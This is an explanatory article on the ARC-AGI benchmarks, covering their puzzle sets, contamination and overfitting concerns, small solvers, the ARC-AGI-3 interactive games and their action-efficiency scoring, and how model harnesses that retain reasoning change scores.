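Chollet also wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors, because the comparison with people would be unfair. Language models are trained on text that covers far more than core knowledge. This training lowers their credit in the formula, whether it counts as priors or experience. A percentage score on the puzzles doesn't account for the training, so two systems with the same score can differ greatly in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

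### A small puzzle

An ARC grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell contains one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as the digits 0 to 9. A puzzle typically has three solved examples. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for a new input, and every cell must be correct.

The puzzle below has two examples. It follows an ARC-AGI-1 training task discussed in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026).

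| Row | Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 5 0 |
| Middle | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 5 0 0 |
| Bottom | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 0 5 |

The position of the 5 in each row explains both examples, where a 5 on the left gives a row of 2s, one in the middle gives 4s and one on the right gives 3s. The answer to the new input is therefore a row of 4s, a row of 2s and a row of 3s. The second example is needed because the first also fits a rule in which the top row always becomes 3s, the middle row 4s and the bottom row 2s. In the second example, the top row becomes 2s. A program that copied the output of either example would get all three rows of the answer wrong.

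Other rules also fit the examples. Beger and colleagues describe a published program that generates more examples of this puzzle on wider grids, dividing each row into three regions. That extension fits the original examples, but they argue that a solver would have little reason to think of it. The solver and the designer need to share a sense of which rule is natural, and core knowledge is supposed to provide it.

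### What each set of puzzles protects against

| Set | Who can see the puzzles | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | Everyone | Nothing, since it exists to teach the format and the core knowledge |
| Public evaluation | Everyone | Very little, since developers can study the puzzles and models can train on them |
| Semi-private (120 in ARC-AGI-2) | ARC Prize and companies whose servers run the tested models | Training on published puzzles and answers |
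| Private (120 in ARC-AGI-2) | ARC Prize | The same, and leaks through those companies' servers |

To test a closed model such as GPT-6, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the company that runs it. The company could keep a copy, so ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for these tests. It tests contest entries on the private set through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. These entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a closed model. They also have little computing power. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, their budget is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

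The contest's "public leaderboard" is public only in that anyone can see the ranking. Its scores come from the semi-private puzzles, so they are stronger evidence than scores on the public evaluation set.

People can solve these puzzles without preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each one that ARC Prize kept. A typical person does not solve them all, as the average score was 60% according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

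### From low scores to 95%

Language models did badly at ARC-AGI-1 for years while their scores on other tests rose quickly. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%. A few months later ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
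|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% |

The July and November 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten models on that list scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the older test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

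Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The harness has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program on the solved examples, and has the model correct it if something is wrong. In the small puzzle above, a program that chose the numbers by row would fail on the second example, so the system could reject it before answering. In most games, a player can't check a whole strategy in advance like this.

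ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set contestants a target of 85% on the private set in 2026, the contest's last year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed it, according to results published on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles.

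*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on the contest's four graphics processors. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices rather than one new idea. This supports the view of Chollet and colleagues, who judged in January that engineering had become the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles.

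### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

A system overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not help with new cases. Hidden puzzles expose the simplest form of overfitting, because a model that has only memorised published answers will fail on them. The Decoder reports a sign of such memorisation in 2025, when Poetiq found that many models did much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. Some of that drop may reflect differences in difficulty, since Poetiq considered the public and semi-private sets more closely matched in ARC-AGI-2 than in ARC-AGI-1.

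Chollet and colleagues describe another problem that testing on hidden puzzles cannot expose. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model trained on many puzzles of this kind can do well on the private ones without having seen them. They believe this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell whether companies intended it.

Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at great length. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The colour code is arbitrary, so the model could not have worked it out from the grids. Someone who knew the ten colours but not their order would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. The model had evidently learned a lot about ARC during training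 and recognised the format from the digits alone.

Recognising the format could help a model by prompting it to treat the digits as a picture and look for the kinds of rules that ARC's designers tend to use. The colour names do not show that the model had seen the particular puzzle, or how much recognising the format helped, which Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure.

ARC Prize also publishes training puzzles for developers to use, and both o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on those from ARC-AGI-1. ARC gives every puzzle a different rule so that developers cannot improve a model's skill simply by adding data, but they can still make it better at the format as a whole if they generate enough similar puzzles. NVARC won in 2025 partly by training on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

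A tester could measure the effect by disguising the puzzles, as Rada and Lisý did with tic-tac-toe. For example, the tester could replace the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols and use an unusual layout for the grid. If the new layout was no harder to read, a large drop in the score would suggest that the model relies on recognising the format.

### Solving a puzzle and using its rule

Beger and colleagues tested whether models that solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. They gave five models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and added five tasks for each:

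- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Decide which of five new input-output pairs follow it.
- Create a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Work backwards from an output to a possible input.

In the small puzzle, the last task might show a row of 3s and ask for a row that could have produced it. The answer would be 0 0 5.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. The five models succeeded at all five added tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Requiring success at all five tasks explains part of that drop, since a model that passes each task 85% of the time, independently of the other tasks, will pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models were also run at low reasoning effort to save money.

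The models often contradicted a rule that they had written correctly as a program. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, but Beger and colleagues ran each task in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program. It had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different answer. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent between runs, passing all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Gemma2, by contrast, ignored a bandit rule that it had written in the same reply.

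Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles by hand, on which the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. The new puzzles were unfamiliar, but Beger and colleagues also estimate that they are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. They did not test people on the five added tasks, so it is unknown how often someone who solves a puzzle would pass them all.

### Systems that have read almost nothing

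If solving these puzzles required broad knowledge, a program that had never read anything should fail. Several such programs have solved a substantial number.

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot (2026) | No neural network | Not given | 13.33% |
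| Model trained from scratch (December 2026) | 76 million parameters | Not given | 35.69% |
| Frieder's entry (December 2026) | 176 billion parameters before compression | Not given | 87.22% |

CompressARC starts with random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on a single puzzle's examples and produces one answer. The training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule that shortens the description is probably right. In the small puzzle, the two example outputs contain 18 digits, but anyone who has the inputs can reproduce them all from three facts (left gives 2, middle gives 4 and right gives 3).

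The Tiny Recursive Model guesses an output and then improves it in up to 16 steps. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a slightly changed version that reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026 but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The model with 76 million parameters did far better on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal. This is higher than the winning score of 2025, although the winning score came from the private set. The network is about 1/2,300 the size of the language model in Frieder's entry.

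These results show that a system can solve about a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without training on internet text, but not that it can do so without knowledge of ARC. A network trained "from scratch" starts with random weights, but small networks often then train on a great many ARC puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes 100,000 passes through a collection of puzzles and altered copies of them. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that trains on both the training and evaluation puzzles, with the evaluation answers hidden. Vakde also notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles, the similarity that makes knowledge-dependent overfitting possible.

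*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) objects that such training puts the benchmark's range of puzzles into the model's weights. An experiment in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) shows that this objection matters more for some systems than for others. When two small models trained only at test time, with no earlier training on other puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model did much worse, while a vision-based model called VARC remained competitive.

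CompressARC avoids this objection because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. But its designers gave it useful knowledge about the puzzles by building symmetries into the network, so that it treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle like the original. Without practice on other puzzles, it solved only 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

### AlexNot and the knowledge of its designers

AlexNot has no neural network. As Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, it builds small programs from ready-made parts, keeps those that reproduce the examples most accurately and briefly, and changes them to produce better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide this search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035.

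Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. But those systems were tested on private puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones. AlexNot and NVARC combined produced a stronger result, scoring 31.53% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for NVARC alone on the private set. The two scores come from different contest rankings, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the higher score suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC cannot.

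AlexNot arguably does have plenty of knowledge, supplied by its designers. If its ready-made parts could already find the odd cell in a row and fill a row with one value, the search would have little left to discover in the small puzzle. Chollet described this other way of obtaining skill, which uses built-in knowledge in place of training data.

In the 2019 paper, however, Chollet recommends building core knowledge into general AI systems, and the puzzles are designed for solvers that already have it. AlexNot's pattern-matchers are therefore a fair starting point as long as they contain only general ideas about objects, numbers and space. If the designers shaped them to fit rules noticed in the public puzzles, they would have built in skill at the test itself. A score on hidden puzzles cannot fully settle whether they did, because those puzzles draw on the same kinds of rules. A better test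 would give AlexNot puzzles that use the same core knowledge but were designed by people who had never worked on ARC.

AlexNot and the small networks show that a good method of searching for a rule can replace a great deal of training on text. Language models still solve many more of the puzzles, but they also use far more computing power, so the comparison does not show that knowledge is the reason. In Frieder's entry, the language model can write a program, test it on the examples and revise it, and its knowledge of programming helps at every step.

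ARC Prize responded to the overfitting by changing both the puzzles and the format. In the next version, ARC-AGI-3, the solver no longer receives solved examples and has to find out what to do by acting.

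## ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, with no text to explain what the controls do or how to win. Learn2Play Bench also hides its rules, but unlike ARC-AGI-3 it describes each situation in words, and a model can guess a lot from words such as "boss" or "lunch".

ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026 with 135 games that designers in its own studio made by hand. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities a player needs: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

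The grid has 64 rows and 64 columns, and each cell has one of 16 colours. The possible controls are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and each game uses some or all of them. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. A language model's prompt tells it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply with an action.

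### Keeping out familiar knowledge

As in the earlier ARC puzzles, the designers allowed only core knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". A descriptive name could also reveal how a game works, so each game has a four-character code, such as ls20.

The designers also wanted every game to be new. To compare two of their own games, they checked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. With existing video games, they only tried to avoid similarities, which is difficult when a game contains walls, blocks and a character that moves.

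ARC Prize published 25 of the games and hid the rest, 55 in a semi-private set and 55 in a private one. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty of material to train on. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are also harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less, and a score on them is a poor predictor of the official score.

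### Playing ls20 for the first time

In the public game ls20, the player moves a character around a map with four arrow keys. A new player first presses the keys to find out which object moves and what blocks it. When the character steps on a white plus on the floor, a small figure in the lower left corner of the screen rotates.

The player then has to work out why that matters. Another figure on the map resembles the one in the corner, so the player can reasonably guess that the two must match. Researchers call the corner figure the key and the other the goal. The plan is then to turn the key until it matches the goal, and to walk into the goal before the moves run out.

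Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, list the changes that the key needs on the first five of the seven levels:

| Level | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | One turn |
| 2 | Three turns |
| 3 | Two turns and one colour change |
| 4 | Three colour changes and one shape change |
| 5 | Two turns, three colour changes and two shape changes |

A player who concludes from level 1 that touching the plus opens the goal will fail on level 2, where one touch is not enough. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that level 2 also adds stations that refill the supply of moves but work only once. By level 5, the tile that turns the key is moving. The key can have any of six shapes, four colours and four orientations, which makes 96 combinations, so it helps to understand what each tile does.

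### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize saw from a 2025 contest on six preview games why it should count actions as well as completed levels. The winning program learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes another program without a language model, which mapped every state it had reached and headed for the nearest untried action. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels. ARC Prize then required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but made allowances for tutorials. Random play solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries.

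The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the level score is (20/40)² = 25%. Thinking, writing notes and running programs do not count as actions.

| Agent's actions (baseline 20) | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 100% |
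| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

The formula in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a maximum of 132%. But the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both give the maximum as 115%.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An uncompleted level scores zero. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of the first three levels scores 0.25 on each, and if it then gets stuck, its game score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 21 = 7.1%. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so fast play on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

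To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least about 4%.

### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 to play for 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received no instructions about the games, and the organisers did not mention AI. Each person could attempt a game only once. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

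At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best person's number of actions. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could leave a player with no chance of matching the second-best person. The same update raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) listed no further scoring changes by late November.

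With an even number of players, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. For example, in six recordings of people playing ls20, level 1 took 13, 15, 15, 17, 23 and 39 actions, so a baseline based on those six alone would be 17.

### Whether people score 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, and that a player who matches the baseline on every level gets 100% by definition. It is not an average of people's scores. Zeng and colleagues label the human score in their chart as 100 "by construction".

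In ARC Prize's data on the public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, r11l, while six of 13 solved ls20 and two of 14 solved bp35. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the hidden ones.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the report's charts that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. This is a rough estimate, but it is a fairer comparison for a typical model run than 100%. The 42% may also understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people seem to have given up long before the time limit, with only $5 at stake. Even the bottom of momom2's range was about 80 times the best model's score that spring.

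### Objections to scoring efficiency

momom2 also objects that squaring makes the score informative only when a player is already close to human efficiency. Posting on the forum Hacker News as Francois, Chollet replied to critics that the formula is meant to discount brute force and reward harder levels, and that it follows a standard measure from robot navigation. That measure does not square the ratio, however. ARC Prize squares it because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise keep half the credit.

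Very different players can also get the same score. In a six-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on level 1 and then fails scores 4.8%. An agent that completes all six levels using about 4.6 times as many actions as the baseline gets the same score, although it must have understood far more of the game.

But inefficiency alone cannot explain scores below 1%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, so a model that completed every level just inside the limit would still score about 4%. A model that scores below 1% must have failed to complete most of the levels.

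Counting actions also penalises exploration. Aioanei and colleagues found that in nine of 18 human plays of ls20, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. One player got the key to match, paused for 3.6 seconds and then stepped back onto the plus, which undid the match. Such an experiment uses extra moves immediately, though it may save some on later levels. The baseline partly allows for this, because the people who set it were exploring too.

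### The first results

| Model | At launch, March 2026 | Technical report, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The launch scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April rules can only raise a given run's score, so GPT-5.4's lower score must have another cause, such as a new run.

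The models' ranking means little. If a hidden game has six levels, completing the first, a tutorial, at the baseline rate adds 4.8% to that game's score and about 0.09 percentage points to the average over 55 games. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% is equivalent to completing about six such tutorials. These results also went out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the summer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

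ARC Prize ran the models without a harness designed for the games. momom2 compares this to forbidding a model to reason in writing on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system should not need special help with a task that ordinary people can do unaided. ARC Prize also found that such help did not carry over well from one game to another. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it scored 0.0% on bp35 with or without the harness.

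ARC Prize concludes from the tr87 result that models can perceive the grids well enough. This conclusion is too strong, because the harness let Opus write programs to examine the grids, and Opus may have relied on them for some of the perception.

*DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that the grids were a large part of the problem. It imitates five of the public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. However, the text versions may have been easier in other ways, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and could not be copied exactly.

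*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a more direct comparison on the first level of ls20. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not finish in 200 to 300 actions when given the grid as numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when given a picture. Banwait ran each condition only once. With a written description and the ability to run code, the model reportedly needed six actions. That is fewer than half as many as the fastest of the six people above, so the counts may not be comparable.

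### What went wrong in 160 runs

In May 2026 ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of 160 runs by the two models on the public games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private set, and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three kinds of error but do not say how many runs each affected.

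The most common error was to notice what an action does without working out what it is for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key pour paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero. In cn04, Opus discovered at step 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it, but then tried to overlap whole shapes. The game requires players to join the pieces at their connectors without overlap.

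In both games, Opus had enough information to know what the controls did, but it did not know the goal. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) makes the same distinction between effects and goals for agents that write a simulation of the game as they play. A simulation can reproduce every change seen so far and still have the wrong condition for winning.

Opus also completed a level without understanding the game. In ka59, it finished level 1 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The game is about pushing and matching shapes, but level 1 was simple enough to finish anyway. The run scored 2.04% for a seven-level game, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, so Opus was not very slow. On level 2, it kept clicking each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

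A success like this misleads the model, which treats it as evidence for the mistaken rule. Aioanei and colleagues recorded a milder case in ls20 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model. The model stepped on the plus, saw the flash that signals a match and concluded that it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened, as it would have under either explanation. The model corrected itself several replies later. A person who steps on the plus again immediately sees that it is still there and still turns the key.

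### Mistaking a new game for an old one

The remaining error came from applying knowledge of other games. The models repeatedly explained what they saw by comparing it to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong, Boulder Dash and others, and then used actions to test those games' rules.

GPT-5.5 scored zero in ls20. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes what GPT-5.5 wrote while playing: the game might be like the arcade game Breakout, with bricks at the top, a paddle, and the object in the centre as the ball. In Breakout, the player slides the paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce the ball into the bricks. A player who believed ls20 worked this way would try to line up the paddle with the ball, and would have no reason to step on the plus or compare the two figures.

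The evidence is too weak to support The Decoder's claim that the assumption ended any chance of progress. GPT-5.5 only suggested that the game could be like Breakout, and it did so in a special mode that ARC Prize used because the model did not return its reasoning in the standard test. That mode encouraged the model to describe how it interpreted the game, which may have produced more comparisons than usual. Without a run in which the model did not compare the game to Breakout, nobody can tell whether it would have done better.

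ar25 shows more clearly how familiar games can get in the way, because GPT-5.5 had already found the right idea. In this game the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflections match a target. GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, but instead of building a plan around it, the model went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement by step 4 and completed the first level. On the second, it discovered that the mirror line could move, then drifted into a theory about punching holes. ARC Prize sees this as a general difference between the two models, with Opus committing too firmly to wrong theories and GPT-5.5 failing to commit to right ones.

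Gemini's search for tea in *Pokémon Blue* was a simpler mistake. Gemini remembered a true fact about a closely related game, and a player could correct the mistake by learning which version the fact applies to. The game ls20 only looks like Breakout, so remembering Breakout better would not have helped GPT-5.5. It needed to notice that its actions were not having the effects they would have in Breakout.

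People make such comparisons too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 completed plays (25.7%), the person compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. Newer models in specialised harnesses did so in 26 of 119 completed plays (21.8%). One person playing bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work.

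The people and the newer models also corrected mistaken beliefs about the rules at similar rates (11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for models). Liu and colleagues analysed only completed plays, so these rates leave out the players who held on to a wrong idea and never finished.

Knowing other games could also sometimes help a model guess the rules in advance, although the designers had tried to make outside knowledge useless. One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire, in which pieces jump over each other, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Both models completed their games. The newer models correctly recognised between 7.3% and 11.3% of the mechanics before encountering them in play, compared with 4.0% for people.

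## ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without retained reasoning

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the harness retained. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the first setup the Standard harness and the second the Provider Adapter (the provider is the company that runs the model). The table gives ARC Prize's scores for the leading models of the second half of 2026.

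| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal, who describes the results as they stood on 4 December. The higher scores for the same models are from ARC Prize's results table. Faisal attributes the higher GPT-6.2 and Gemini scores to a provider adapter, and Fable's 97.7% presumably came from one too.

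Fable 5.2 scores 11 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 with the Standard harness but two points lower with the Provider Adapter.

### What each harness carries from one move to the next

The model makes one move per reply. Before each reply, a reasoning model usually works through the problem in text that the user does not see. The harnesses differ in what they do with this text and the rest of the history after the move.

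| From earlier moves | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Grids and actions | Recent ones | Kept until compaction shortens the history |
| Notes in the model's replies | Those it chooses to carry forward | Kept until compaction shortens the history |
| Private reasoning | Discarded | Retained, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read |

Suppose a model on the second level of ls20 has worked out that the key must match the goal and needs two more rotations. In the Standard harness, after its next move, it can see that it stepped on the plus and that the key rotated, but it has to work out why it made the move again unless it wrote the reason down. With the Provider Adapter, it can continue from its earlier reasoning.

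The Standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's description in July. A 64 × 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 grids would fit. People needed between 13 and 39 actions for the first level of ls20 alone, so a model that took many actions could lose the record of its first experiments by the second level.

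ARC Prize encouraged models to take notes. Its announcement *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a leading score of 1.5%, linked to a new version of the prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. Sol came later and still scored only 7.8%.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. In Sol's attempts, OpenAI saw that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI then reran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retains private reasoning between moves, and the other compacts a long history instead of cutting off its oldest part.

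Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI explains that Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so the experiment does not show a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, and it sells the interface that provides them. The improved score was below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, based on ARC Prize's records of people playing.

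### Astra at different levels of reasoning effort

ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
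| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 36 points instead of 37. The six Provider Adapter scores are also so close together that 99.9% may be partly due to luck.

Reasoning effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to work out the game again on every turn needs a lot of reasoning each time, while one that keeps its earlier conclusions needs only a little more.

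The results with no reasoning effort are more surprising. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness, although a model that does no private reasoning has none to retain. The Standard score was also twice what Astra scored there at low effort. Astra may have written its reasoning in its visible replies instead, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the random chess boards. Even the Standard harness could then have kept some of it. Compaction may also explain much of the difference between the harnesses. Testing each feature of the Provider Adapter separately would help to settle this.

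Retaining more information did not make the runs more expensive. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, which represents the typical person who completed a level, on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. The benchmark score doesn't reflect most of this lead because it caps each level's score at 115%.

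ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so the difficulty is in working out the mechanics. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved, and brute-force search programs still do.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it reached this result. In s5i5, a game with pieces that change length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 are colours, and the other numbers are target lengths. It also recorded which cells to click to rotate or resize a piece. In another game, wa30, it wrote a short line with the turn number, the player's position and direction, and a note that the player was carrying nothing.

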